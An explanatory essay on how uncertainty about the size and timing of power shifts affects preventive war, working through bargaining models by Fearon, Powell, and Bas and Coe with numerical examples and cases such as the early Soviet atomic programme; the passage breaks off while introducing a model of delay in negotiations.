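# Uncertainty about the size and timing of power shifts as a cause of war

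## Why a coming power shift can cause war

A power shift is a change in how well each of two states would do in a war between them. A state that would lose a war today might win one in ten years if its economy outgrows its rival's or its engineers come close to a new weapon. The state that stands to gain is called the rising state, and the other is the declining state. A declining state that sees the shift coming may attack while it still has the better chance. Political scientists call such an attack a preventive war, a term that here covers anything from a limited strike on a weapons plant to a full invasion. Historians have long used the idea. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) quotes A. J. P. Taylor's judgment that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

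The simplest models of preventive war assume that both governments know how large the shift will be and when it will come. Real governments seldom know either. Whether this uncertainty makes war more or less likely depends on what they don't know and whether the other side knows it. The explanation starts with the case in which both governments are fully informed.

### Why war needs explaining at all

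Fearon objects that explaining preventive war as a choice to fight now rather than later, on worse terms, leaves out bargaining. War destroys lives and property, so the two sides have less between them afterward than before, and both would have done better to agree in advance on whatever division the fighting produced. He illustrates this with two players who can either agree on how to divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100, so it is worth an average of $30 to each (half of $100, less $20). Neither should accept less than $30, and any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

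The general version replaces the money with a stake of size 1, such as a disputed territory. Suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and the war would cost them cA and cB respectively. War is then worth p − cA to state A and 1 − p − cB to state B, and both prefer peace if A's share lies anywhere between p − cA and p + cB. Theorists call this interval the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of war to both sides. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a university lecture on these models, infers that even a state that is certain to lose can keep part of the stake, because its enemy also wants to avoid the cost of fighting.

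Fearon needs a few assumptions for this result, and the one most open to doubt is that the two sides can divide the stake. Two princes, for example, cannot share one throne. Fearon accepted such indivisible issues as a logically possible cause of war, but not a very convincing one, since states can usually add money or some other issue to the deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that indivisibility is not a separate cause. The princes could draw lots for the throne, with odds equal to their chances in a war, and both could expect to do better than by fighting because they would avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser of the draw could refuse to honour it, which is a commitment problem. On Powell's account, bargaining between rational states therefore fails because of either private information or a commitment problem.

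### Private information

Private information is something one side knows and the other does not, such as the quality of its troops or how much it would suffer before giving way. In the $100 example, if each player felt sure of winning, each would value the fight at $80, and no split could give both of them that much.

Fearon does not think this kind of disagreement explains war by itself. Two rational governments with the same facts should arrive at the same odds. If one government has facts that the other lacks, both could gain by sharing them, since an agreed estimate would reveal a bargain better than war. But each side also wants good terms, which gives it a reason to mislead the other. A weak state has reason to call itself strong, and a strong state may prefer to look weak and keep the advantage of surprise. Governments therefore have little reason to believe each other's words alone.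 Actions that a bluffing state would be unwilling to take are more convincing, but such actions, like mobilising an army, can themselves make war more likely.

China's entry into the Korean War is Slantchev's example of a strong state that hid its strength. In 1950 the United States wanted to occupy North Korea but did not want to fight China over it. American planes searched for Chinese troop movements, and American intelligence for war preparations in Beijing. They found nothing, and the Americans went north, where they ran into a Chinese army. China had secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into the country, marching only at night. Slantchev thinks it fairly clear that the Americans would have stayed out if they had known. But China had almost no air force, and revealing its soldiers would have exposed them to destruction by American bombers.

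### Commitment problems

Scholars have focused mostly on private information, and Powell thinks this has distorted their reading of some wars. In the standard models of private information, two states that knew everything about each other would always settle. He contrasts this with the approach of war in 1939. During the 1930s, British leaders were deeply unsure how much Hitler wanted, and they made concessions partly to find out. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, their growing confidence that they understood him made them readier to fight, because they concluded that no concession they could accept would satisfy him. Powell grants that any account of the 1930s must include uncertainty, and Hitler may have doubted that Britain would stand by Poland. Still, it is hard to see 1939 as a war that fuller information would have prevented.

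Even when both sides have complete information, a commitment problem can remain. Both may know of a bargain they prefer to war, yet one of them would have reason to break it later. The injured state could not go to court, as a party within a country can, because no court can compel a powerful government to keep its word. When a power shift is coming, this problem arises because the rising state cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its future strength, or not to arm in the first place.

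### When a declining state attacks

When both governments know the size and date of a coming power shift, the rising state wants to avoid war while it is still weak, so it has good reason to buy the other side off. It can give up the whole stake today, but it cannot credibly promise to do the same later, because once it is stronger it will be able to get more by threatening war than the promise left it. Powell calculates that the most it can credibly offer is everything now and, later, everything except what it could then secure by fighting.

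When the size and timing of a coming power shift are fully known, the declining state starts a preventive war if fighting now is worth more to it than having the whole stake today plus what it will hold after the shift.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the condition. The stake is worth 1 in every period. The discount factor is 0.9, meaning that a gain in the next period is worth nine-tenths of the same gain now, so holding the whole stake forever is worth 10 today. The winner of a war keeps the stake permanently, but war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 per period forever, a loss worth 1 today. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.9 today and 0.5 from the next period onwards.

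War now gives the declining state nine-tenths of 10, minus costs of 1, for a total of 8. After the shift, the rising state could get 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per period by fighting, so it will leave the declining state at most 0.6 per period. That stream is worth 6 when it begins and 5.4 today. Even if the declining state also gets the whole of today's stake, which is worth 1, peace gives it at most 6.4. This is less than the 8 it expects from war, so it attacks.

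Both states do worse in this war than they would under a permanent division that gave the declining state 0.85 per period. That division would be worth 8.5 to the declining state, compared with 8 from war, and 1.5 to the rising state, compared with 0 from war (its one-in-ten chance of winning is worth 1, and its costs are 1). Both would sign a treaty on these terms if they expected it to last. But after the shift the rising state would be getting 0.15 per period under the treaty when it could get 0.4 by fighting, so both governments can see today that the treaty would not last.

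If the declining state's chance falls only to 0.8, the rising state could secure just 0.1 per period by war. It can therefore credibly leave 0.9 to its rival, so the best peace is worth 1 + 8.1 = 9.1 and peace holds. The declining state would do equally well from war and peace if its chance fell by about 0.22, from 0.9 to about 0.68.

In symbols, let p be the declining state's chance of winning today, q its chance after the shift, c each side's cost per period and δ the discount factor. The declining state attacks if

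(p − c)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ(q + c)/(1 − δ).

The left side is the value of war and the right side is the value of the best peace. As the states become very patient (δ close to 1), the condition reduces to p − q > 2c, so the fall in the chance of winning must exceed the cost of war per period. Powell states an equivalent condition from the rising state's side, in which bargaining breaks down when what that state could secure by fighting grows by more than the surplus that peace preserves. In the illustration, the rising state's value for war grows from 0 to 4, or 3.6 after discounting, which exceeds the surplus of 2, the cost of war.

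The break-even figure also depends on which state sets the terms after power has shifted. The calculation above gives the declining state the whole benefit of avoiding war, as does Powell's version, in which that state makes the offers. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the demands and raises them until the declining state is only just willing to accept, so the declining state keeps no more than its war value.

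| Declining state's chance of winning after the shift | War now | Best peace if the declining state sets later terms | Best peace if the rising state sets later terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| 0.68 | 8 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6.4 | 4.6 |

If the rising state controls the later negotiations, the break-even shift drops from 0.22 to about 0.02, so even the fall to 0.8 leads to war. The cautious figure is therefore 0.22, because any larger shift leads to war however the states bargain. Peace is possible after a smaller shift, but it may depend on which state controls the later negotiations.

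The declining state fears the settlement it would have to accept after the power shift. People often misread this as fear of a later attack. Slantchev stresses that expecting an attack is not its reason for fighting, and in the model none comes later, because the two sides settle after the shift. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait. Nobody thought Iraq would invade the United States if it went on to take Saudi Arabia, but control of so much oil would have given Iraq a great deal of leverage over a country that relied on that oil. Even a sincere promise by the rising state never to attack therefore doesn't address the declining state's fear. Fearon adds that the declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting later rather than giving in to larger demands, it would lose no bargaining power and would not need to attack now.

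The model simplifies war by assuming that it settles the contest permanently, whoever wins. A strike that only sets a weapons programme back by a few years achieves less, and the declining state may have to strike again later. The mechanism also applies beyond weapons and economic growth. Powell finds it in pre-emptive attacks, where a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, and in disputes over militarily valuable territory, such as the Golan Heights, where a state that makes a concession now is weaker in the next round.

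### Slow shifts

Powell's condition concerns the shift from one period to the next, and he concludes that large, rapid shifts lead to war. Colin Krainin showed in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) that slow shifts can also lead to war, because small shifts add up.

In the illustration, if the declining state's chance of winning falls by only 0.1 per period, from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.7, and then stops falling, the two states can avoid war. The rising state can give its rival the whole stake for two periods and 0.8 per period after that. This peace is worth about 8.4 to the declining state, so it does not gain by attacking. If the decline continues for one more period, to 0.6, the best peace is worth only about 7.8, and the declining state attacks at the outset, even though no single step comes near 0.22. A slow decline helps somewhat because it gives the rising state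 longer to make concessions, but this benefit is limited.

### What the two sides may not know

A real government has to guess every number in this calculation, and there are four things it may not know about the power shift itself.

- The date. Both states may expect a new weapon without knowing the year in which it will work. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe built a model around this case in 2012.
- The rival's progress. A programme exists, but the declining state cannot see how far along it is.
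- The decision to arm. There may be no programme at all. The shift is then something that the rival chooses, perhaps in secret, as in the model by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro.
- The size of the shift. The declining state may know that the programme exists and when it will finish, and still not know what the result will be worth in a war. In the illustration this is the difference between a fall to 0.5, which means war, and a fall to 0.8, which (on the cautious reckoning) does not.

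Each of these can lead to a mistaken preventive war, one against a state that was not arming or whose gain would have been too small to justify the war. A government that expects a fall to 0.5 but faces a fall only to 0.8 will start a war worth 8 to it when it could have had a peace worth up to 9.1.

Who lacks the information matters just as much. A rival knows whether it has decided to arm, but the other side may not, so this is private information. Even the engineers may not know when an untried technology will start to work, so neither side does, and this is shared uncertainty. A single programme can easily involve both, since a government knows how many engineers it has hired but not whether they will succeed.

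Shared uncertainty about the present balance of power need not be dangerous. Slantchev considers two states that do not know whether state A is strong or weak. If A is strong it wins with probability pH, and if it is weak with the lower probability pL. State A believes with probability qA that it is strong, and state B believes this of A with probability qB. War is then certain if

(qA − qB)(pH − pL) > cA + cB.

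If the two governments hold the same belief, the left side is zero and a bargain exists, even if both know very little. Fearon would add that rational governments with the same evidence should hold the same belief.

Shared uncertainty about the future balance of power does not remove the limit on what the rising state can promise. The declining state has to weigh war now against the average of the settlements it might face later. Even if both governments agree on that average, it may be too low for the declining state to choose peace. Talking does not help, since neither government has anything to disclose. If the rival has private information, it could in principle disclose it by opening its laboratories to inspectors. But its word alone would not show whether it is arming, because a state that is arming has good reason to deny it, and a state that is not will deny it too.

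## When the date of the shift is uncertain

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its leaders knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build one, but not when it would succeed. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) models this kind of situation. Earlier models fixed the date of the power shift in advance, but in this one chance determines when the second state gets the new weapon, so the shift could come next year or in thirty years.

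Two states divide a stake, as in the earlier illustration, and only one of them has the new weapon. It is the declining state, because it will lose its advantage when its rival, the rising state, catches up. In each period one state proposes a division of the stake. The other can accept it, refuse it and leave the existing division in place, or go to war, which again settles the matter for good. If there is no war, the rising state gets the weapon before the next period with probability λ, called the arrival rate. With a constant arrival rate of 10%, the weapon takes ten periods to arrive on average, but it could arrive in the first. Both governments know the arrival rate but not the date, so the uncertainty is shared. Once both have the weapon, power does not shift again and they settle.

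Bas and Coe assume that neither state can influence the rate at which the new weapon arrives. They defend this assumption for weapons whose benefits to the rising state far exceed their cost, and for cases in which neither side could police an agreement not to build them. In their model, the declining state also cannot restore the balance by building more of its old weapons, and the rising state cannot make up for the shift by handing over territory in advance. They argue that a weapon important enough to cause war would be too important to offset in either way. They omit limited strikes for simplicity. A state might prefer a strike to a full war if the strike involved small enough losses, but its reason for fighting would be the same.

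### How soon the shift must be likely

In the earlier example, the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.9 to 0.5. War today is worth 8 to that state, while the most it can keep after the shift, 0.6 per period, is worth 6.

Suppose the declining state delays its attack by one period. In return, the rising state can offer at most the whole stake for that period, worth 1, whereas war yields 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per period. The delay therefore gains the declining state at most 0.2. But if the weapon arrives in the meantime, the declining state would have 6 instead of 8, a loss of 2 in the next period, or 1.8 today. Waiting is worthwhile if 1.8 times the arrival rate is less than 0.2, so the arrival rate must be below about 11%. Above that, no offer is good enough, and the declining state attacks.

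Bas and Coe prove the general version. In the notation used earlier, the declining state attacks if

p − c + λ(p − q)δ/(1 − δ) > 1 + 2cλδ/(1 − δ).

If the shift is certain to come in the next period (λ = 1), this is the same as the condition for a known shift. When the shift p − q is larger than 2c, the total cost of war, rearranging the condition gives the arrival rate above which war occurs:

λ > (1 − δ)(1 − p + c) / [δ(p − q − 2c)].

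| Arrival rate per period | Average wait for the weapon, in periods | War now | Best peace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 8 | 8.8 | Peace |
| 8% | 12.5 | 8 | 8.3 | Peace |
| 11.1% | 9 | 8 | 8.0 | Break-even |
| 20% | 5 | 8 | 7.4 | War |
| 100% | 1 | 8 | 6.4 | War |

A large shift is therefore no longer enough to cause war unless it is also likely to happen soon. In this illustration, even a weapon that left the declining state with no chance of winning would not lead to war if the arrival rate were below about 3%. And if the shift is no larger than the total cost of war, the declining state will not attack even when it is sure that the weapon is about to arrive.

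The 11% threshold comes from invented numbers and is quite sensitive to them. A more patient state, which values the next period's gains at 97% of today's, would attack at any arrival rate above about 3%. The threshold also falls to about 5.6% if the rising state sets the terms after the shift and leaves its rival only 0.4 per period.

In Powell's model, wars occur just before large, rapid shifts. Bas and Coe expect a weaker link between wars and actual shifts, because governments act on the shift they expect, which may differ from the one that occurs. A state may attack a rival that was still twenty years from having a weapon, or hold back a month before its rival acquires one, and either decision can be sound given the information the government had.

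### A shift expected soon: the Musket Wars

One of Bas and Coe's worked cases ends in war, with the same chances and costs as the illustration and an arrival rate of 20%. They match it to the Musket Wars, a series of conflicts between Māori tribes in New Zealand in the early nineteenth century. European trading and whaling ships called mostly on the northern coast, so the tribes there acquired muskets first and raided tribes further south that had none. Earlier fighting between tribes had been occasional and often killed few people. The Musket Wars killed around 20,000, according to the online encyclopedia Te Ara, although nobody knows the true number. The government history site NZHistory estimates that the whole Māori population was perhaps 100,000.

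In Bas and Coe's interpretation, the armed tribes knew that European ships would soon reach other harbours. Their advantage was temporary, and no concession from an unarmed neighbour could make up for losing it, so they tried to conquer or enslave their rivals while they could.

Bas and Coe infer this motive from the circumstances, and New Zealand historians describe another. Many accounts hold Hongi Hika, a chief of the northern Ngāpuhi, responsible for starting the wars. In 1807 or 1808 Ngāti Whātua, a rival tribe armed only with traditional hand weapons, ambushed a Ngāpuhi force that had muskets and killed Hongi Hika's uncle and two of his brothers. According to NZHistory's *Hongi Hika*, he felt obliged to avenge the defeat. A chief who wanted revenge would also have preferred to attack while his enemies had few guns, so the timing of the raids fits both motives.

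The end of the wars fits the model loosely. In the model there is no war once both sides have the weapon, and the fighting died down after muskets had spread. But it lasted into the 1830s, even though tribes everywhere had soon begun trading for muskets. NZHistory's *The Musket Wars* attributes the end of the fighting to the rising cost of campaigns and the toll of European diseases.

### An arrival rate that rises

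A weapons programme usually comes closer to success each year, so Bas and Coe also let the arrival rate rise for a time before it levels off. They prove that if the shift is larger than the total cost of war, the case for attacking grows stronger as the rate rises. While the weapon still seems far off, the declining state waits in order to postpone the cost of war. It attacks once the danger of waiting another period outweighs the gain from postponement. In the illustration, it attacks as soon as the rate passes 11%.

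A declining state that waits to attack knowingly accepts the risk that its rival will get the weapon first. Suppose the arrival rate is 2% in the first period and rises by two percentage points each period. The declining state plans to attack in the sixth period, when the rate reaches 12%, but there is a 27% chance that its rival will have the weapon before then. Bas and Coe describe such a rival as lucky. Historians who see a state let a rival arm without a fight may conclude that it had decided to accept the outcome, when in fact it planned to attack later and the rival armed sooner.

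The outcome also depends on how much the declining state can see of its rival's weapons programme. If the programme is fully visible, the declining state may be able to tell, for example, that the weapon will be ready after twelve periods. It can then wait safely until the last period. The chance that the weapon arrives in that period is effectively 100%, so the declining state attacks just before the weapon is finished.

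The declining state cannot see the second rival's progress. It knows that the programme exists, but it can only estimate that the chance of success is 8% in each period, which means an average wait of 12.5 periods. Since 8% is below the threshold, the state never attacks. The rival has a 57% chance of getting the weapon within ten periods and an 81% chance within twenty.

This result depends heavily on the estimate staying at 8%. A government that knew a programme had been running for fifteen years might well raise its estimate, and it would attack if the estimate passed 11%. Bas and Coe allow for both possibilities. If the technology is difficult, the possible dates may be so spread out that no period ever seems urgent. Or the estimate may rise slowly and eventually lead to an attack, which still gives the rival more time in which it might finish first. The decision not to attack at 8% also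 depends on the declining state expecting to keep 0.6 per period after the shift. If it expected to keep only 0.4, the threshold would be 5.6% and it would attack the second rival at once.

### What the Americans expected of the Soviet Union

Bas and Coe use the Soviet bomb as their example of a rising arrival rate. American policymakers widely agreed that the shift would be large, but they were much less sure when it would come. They expected a Soviet bomb to take away a major American advantage, make the weakness of American conventional forces in Europe more serious, and expose the United States itself to a devastating surprise attack.

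The Office of Reports and Estimates, which became the CIA's analytical branch, was responsible for forecasting the first Soviet atomic bomb. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, follows its forecasts from October 1946, when it expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 it thought a bomb before 1953 doubtful and was almost certain that there would be none before 1951. By July 1948 it considered mid-1953 the most probable date. The *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest date at which a bomb was even "remotely possible". The office repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

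According to the online magazine War on the Rocks, Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, predicted that the Soviets would take twenty years to build an atomic bomb, and President Truman thought they never would.

The office had little direct evidence. The Soviet interior ministry ran the programme in great secrecy, and by March 1948 CIA field officers were complaining that no useful scientific information was coming out of the country. The analysts therefore reasoned from the supply of uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed no rich ore in the Soviet Union, and the United States and Britain had moved quickly to control the sources abroad. The analysts estimated the pace of the work from the American project. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942. If the Soviets then worked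 as fast as the Americans had, they could not have a bomb before January 1950. The analysts meant this as the worst case, but the first Soviet test came four months before that date.

Both parts of this reasoning were wrong. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable uranium in the Urals, though Western analysts had no direct evidence of this. The American timetable also did not account for what the Soviets gained from espionage, German scientists and knowing that a bomb would work.

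The office did have a good clue from an engineer at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet-occupied part of Germany, who reported that the plant was making large amounts of very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. Shipments reached 30 tons a month, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure could be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and Steury sees no non-nuclear use for so much of it. The shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts understood that this pointed to two large plutonium reactors. But they trusted their figures for Soviet ore, which were too low to supply such reactors, so they kept their forecast.

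Bas and Coe convert the forecasts into arrival rates, the chance in each year that the Soviets would get the bomb. The Americans thought this chance was very low through 1950, slightly higher in 1951 and 1952, and substantial only from 1953. A government with those beliefs could reasonably put off both a preventive war and the expense of preparing for one.

### Why the United States did not attack

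*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) shows from military records that preventive war had supporters in Washington. A board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini reported in 1947 that the United States must be prepared to use "offensive measures" before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the report to President Truman with the relevant paragraphs in brackets so that he would consider them carefully, and told him that such a change of policy was a political decision for him to make. Preventive war never became official policy.

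These officers mainly feared a surprise atomic attack on American cities. The declining state in the bargaining models fears the settlement it would have to accept from a stronger rival. Either fear can lead to support for a first strike, so such support is weak evidence that anyone was reasoning as Bas and Coe suppose.

The usual explanation for American restraint is that war would have been too damaging. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet army could have retaliated in Europe. The United States also had few bombs and did not know enough about the Soviet programme to destroy it with a limited strike. In 1949 a military study, the Harmon Report, examined an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. According to Gentile, the report found that the attack would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but might unite the population and strengthen its will to fight.

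Other scholars stress moral objections. An unprovoked attack would have killed millions of civilians, and American leaders doubted that the public would support it. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." The memoirs are doubtful evidence of what he thought at the time, since Gentile finds that he read later ideas about deterrence back into the 1940s. Bas and Coe quote a note Truman wrote to himself in June 1946, proposing to build plenty of atomic bombs and "drop one on Stalin".

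Another explanation is that the United States was exhausted after the Second World War and unwilling to accept the casualties of another great war, though it might become more willing to fight as the years passed. If so, Washington had another reason to wait, and Stalin had a reason to finish his bomb quickly.

Bas and Coe think the argument from cost overlooks that the United States was unready for war partly by choice. When it rearmed, from 1950, it greatly strengthened its forces in only two years. It could have done the same from 1946, but its leaders expected to have until about 1953 and so had no need to hurry.

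The illustration shows why the effects of the cost of war and the expected date of the shift are so hard to tell apart. If the declining state's cost of war doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 per period, the lowest arrival rate at which it attacks rises from 11% to 33%. At a cost of 0.3 it never attacks. So a state that expects a low-cost war and a distant weapon behaves the same way as one that expects a high-cost war and a weapon that may come fairly soon. Moral objections and exhaustion have the same effect as a higher cost.

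Bas and Coe admit that their model cannot show which of these explanations is right. They claim only that the usual evidence for the argument from cost is inconclusive, because a country that was merely waiting would also have been unprepared and free to voice moral doubts.

The reaction to the Soviet test gives their explanation some support. The secretary of the Air Force, Stuart Symington, concluded that the United States had to speed up its build-up because Soviet technical ability was "much greater than our most pessimistic experts had previously believed", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. In April 1950 the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a review of American strategy, called the Soviet threat "more immediate than had previously been estimated" and recommended substantially larger forces. Both reactions came before the Korean War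 began in June, but most of the build-up took place after that, so the test cannot fully explain it.

Differences among American officials also hint that beliefs about the date mattered. General Albert Wedemeyer, a member of the Bikini board, warned in January 1947 that the Soviets would have atomic weapons within a few years, and the board later recommended being ready to strike first. Truman, who reportedly thought the Soviets would never build a bomb, did not take up the idea. But a general and a president differ in many other ways that could explain the disagreement.

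American intelligence work fits the waiting explanation less well. A government that planned to strike shortly before its rival succeeded would watch that rival's progress closely. Steury counts about 80 estimates by the CIA's analysts between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to Soviet atomic energy. The government did build a network to detect atomic explosions, which was operating regularly by the spring of 1949, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. But the network could detect a test only after it happened, too late to prevent the first bomb.

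Some of the most open calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the Soviet test, although by Bas and Coe's reasoning the case for it should have disappeared by then. They treat the test as the moment when power shifted, partly because the Soviets had delayed it until they had enough material for more bombs. In August 1950 the secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The Air Force removed General Orvil Anderson as head of its war college after he recommended a preventive war in an interview.

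These calls make more sense if the shift was still under way. *NSC 68* warned that the Soviets might be able to deliver a very heavy surprise attack within four or five years. In the meantime, the National Security Council thought, the United States probably had enough atomic weapons to strike a powerful blow and "open the road to victory in a long war". So in 1950 American leaders expected a further large shift within a few years, and they still did not attack. War had become more dangerous now that the Soviets had a bomb. A distant date can no longer explain American restraint at that point, so the harm they expected from war or moral objections must explain much of it.

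## When a rival's progress is hidden

A government that knows its rival is building a weapon still has to find out how far the work has gone. In the arrival-rate model, it learns nothing until the weapon appears. Real governments have spies, satellites and sometimes inspectors, and occasionally get definite information from them. Bas and Coe added such reports to their theory in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). Coe's *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012) includes a longer early version that he wrote with Bas.

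### One period of the model

The rising state has to pass two stages before it has a nuclear weapon. The first might be producing enough fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes) and the second building a bomb that works. Adding more stages would not change the pattern. Each period runs in the same order:

1. The declining state hears from its intelligence services. With probability σ it learns which stage the programme is in. Otherwise it learns nothing.
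2. It revises its belief about the stage.
3. It attacks, or it proposes a division of the stake. If the rival refuses the proposal, they fight.
4. The rival decides whether to work on the weapon.
5. Chance decides whether the work succeeds. A rival in the first stage completes it with probability ε, and a rival in the second stage completes the weapon with probability λ. A lucky rival can pass both stages in one period, with probability ελ.

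If the rival gets the weapon, both governments know at once, for example because the rival tests it, and they settle as in the earlier model.

The declining state also receives reports on whether the rival is working on the weapon at all, but these make no difference because, as Bas and Coe prove, the rival always works on it without an agreement. In the model, the rival gives up nothing by doing so, nobody punishes it for trying, and it would get better terms once it had nuclear weapons. Bas and Coe analyse agreements separately and find them most likely when a programme is either rudimentary or apparently close to success.

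If the declining state knows that its rival has reached the second stage, it faces the same choice as in the arrival-rate model, with λ as the arrival rate. In the running example, it attacks if λ is above about 11%. If λ is lower, it doesn't attack at either stage, because a less advanced programme is even less urgent. The interesting case is when λ is high enough that the declining state would attack if it knew the second stage had begun, but it usually cannot see which stage its rival has reached.

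### How silence becomes suspicion

Suppose each stage has a 20% chance of success per period, and the declining state has a 20% chance per period of receiving a definite report. Its chances and costs in war are the same as before. It knows at the start that the programme is in the first stage, so the risk of a finished weapon by the next period is only 4%, and it waits.

The longer no report arrives, the more likely it is that the rival's programme has reached the second stage unseen. The probability is 17% after one period without a report, 38% after three and 55% after six. By then the risk that the rival will finish a weapon in the next period has risen to about 13%, and the declining state attacks.

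The risk had already reached 11% after four blank periods, so the declining state waits longer than the arrival-rate model would predict. It waits because the next report may show that the rival is still in the first stage, in which case the declining state can put off the war and keep the benefits of peace. Bas and Coe found no general formula for the length of the wait, so they had to compute it for each set of numbers. The six periods here come from the same kind of calculation.

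A long silence does not always make the declining state nearly certain that its rival is close to a bomb. When a period passes without news, the rival has had more time to advance but has not produced a bomb. If the second stage is harder than the first, a rival that has been working for years has probably passed the first and got stuck in the second. If the second stage is easier, a rival that had reached it would probably have finished by now. With a 30% chance of passing the first stage and a 50% chance of passing the second, the declining state's estimate of the chance that its rival is in the second stage never rises above 43%, however long the silence lasts. The declining state may then never be suspicious enough to attack without a report.

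### What chance decides

The same two governments, with the same strengths and costs, can end up in very different places. Coe describes four paths and matches each to cases:

- The rival passes both stages quickly and surprises everyone, as the Soviet Union did between 1945 and 1949.
- A report shows that the programme has reached the second stage, and the declining state attacks at once. Coe's examples are Israel's attacks on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007.
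- No report comes, suspicion builds, and the declining state attacks without knowing. Coe suggests Egypt and the Israeli programme in the 1960s, but this is a poor example, since Israel struck first in the war of 1967.
- Suspicion builds towards an attack until a reassuring report arrives, and then the process starts again. Coe sees this in Iraq during the 1990s, when the United States prepared for war until inspectors found only rudimentary programmes. (The invasion of 2003 raised the different problem of whether Iraq had a programme at all.)

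Coe thinks American intelligence would get definite information about a programme's stage between once every ten years and once every two. If each period is a year, the chance of getting it in each one is between 10% and 50%. The table shows how the illustration ends, on average, across that range.

| Chance of a definite report per period | Blank periods before an attack | Rival gets the weapon | Attack after a report of the second stage | Attack on suspicion, rival in the second stage | Attack on suspicion, rival still in the first stage |
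|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 36% | 14% | 25% | 25% |
| 20% | 6 | 41% | 33% | 14% | 12% |
| 50% | 9 | 33% | 67% | under 1% | under 1% |

Bas and Coe call the wars in the last column mistaken, but "premature" describes them better. These wars differ from preventive wars against states that were not arming, because the rival was trying to get the weapon and the attacker was wrong only about the rival's progress.

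Better intelligence nearly eliminates premature wars, but it doesn't steadily reduce the rival's chance of getting the weapon. Raising the chance of a report from 10% to 20% increases the rival's chance of getting the weapon from 36% to 41%. The declining state is more willing to wait because it expects news, and reassuring news gives the rival more time. The risk of discovery outweighs these effects only when reports are frequent. Bas and Coe find the same pattern when intelligence is poor to begin with.

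They find a similarly counterintuitive result for the speed of the programme. A large increase in speed generally makes the rival less likely to get the weapon, because the declining state more than makes up for it by attacking sooner. By the same reasoning, sabotage or export controls that slow a programme can help it succeed.

These results assume that any report about the programme's stage is true. According to Coe, if some reports were false, the declining state would need more than one alarming report to be convinced and would be less reassured by a favourable one, and premature wars would become more common.

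### Do attacks come when success seems near?

If governments behave like this, attacks should cluster in the years when a programme seems close to success. Bas and Coe tested this with two sets of records. The first, from Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, covers every occasion between 1941 and 2000 on which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Bas and Coe added the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the 2007 strike on Syria. The second is a collection of American intelligence estimates of when each programme would produce a weapon. They counted a programme as nearing success if the earliest likely date was four years away or less.

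The results support the prediction. In peacetime, the likelihood of an attack was about 6% when a programme seemed to be nearing success and 1.9% when it did not, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*. States were also more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near. The article reports a dataset of 219 cases, which are presumably years of individual programmes. If so, the comparison of attack rates is based on about a dozen attacks at most.

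Bas and Coe present their finding as contrary to previous studies. They probably depart most clearly from Fuhrmann and Kreps, who found that states were more likely to attack when they believed the rival might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways, and that fear of retaliation did little to hold them back. Both explanations can be true, because the threat from a rival may determine whether a state would ever attack it, while the progress of the programme determines when.

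The strikes on the Iraqi and Syrian reactors, two of the best-known attacks, fit the timing badly. In the early version, they were examples of a discovery followed by an attack. For the 2016 test, Bas and Coe coded both programmes as still in the first stage, since neither reactor was finished, and assumed that no potential attacker thought either was nearing success. Israel's government said in 1981 that it had to strike the Iraqi reactor before it held nuclear fuel, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The date of that strike therefore depended partly on when bombing would become too harmful, which might be years before a bomb was ready.

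The data also required a good deal of judgment. Bas and Coe had estimates only from the United States, so they mostly had to assume that other potential attackers shared them. They dropped the American and British attacks on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 because they judged that these were meant to punish Iraq for breaking the Gulf War settlement. They also assumed that Iraq would have built a bomb if the Gulf War had not interrupted its work. They report that several of their most debatable choices made no real difference to the results.

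### When talks drag on

Governments also look for signs of a power shift in how a rival negotiates. A rival that keeps postponing talks may be buying time to arm or find allies, or it may have a sick minister or a slow bureaucracy. Dong (2023), in *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation*, models a declining state that sees the delay but not the reason for it.

The declining state's rival is either rising or static. A rising rival wants to stall because it will become stronger if talks are delayed. A static rival will not become stronger, and it wants to settle soon because the existing division gives it less than its strength would justify. But accidents sometimes delay its talks too. After a delay, the declining state either fights or waits.

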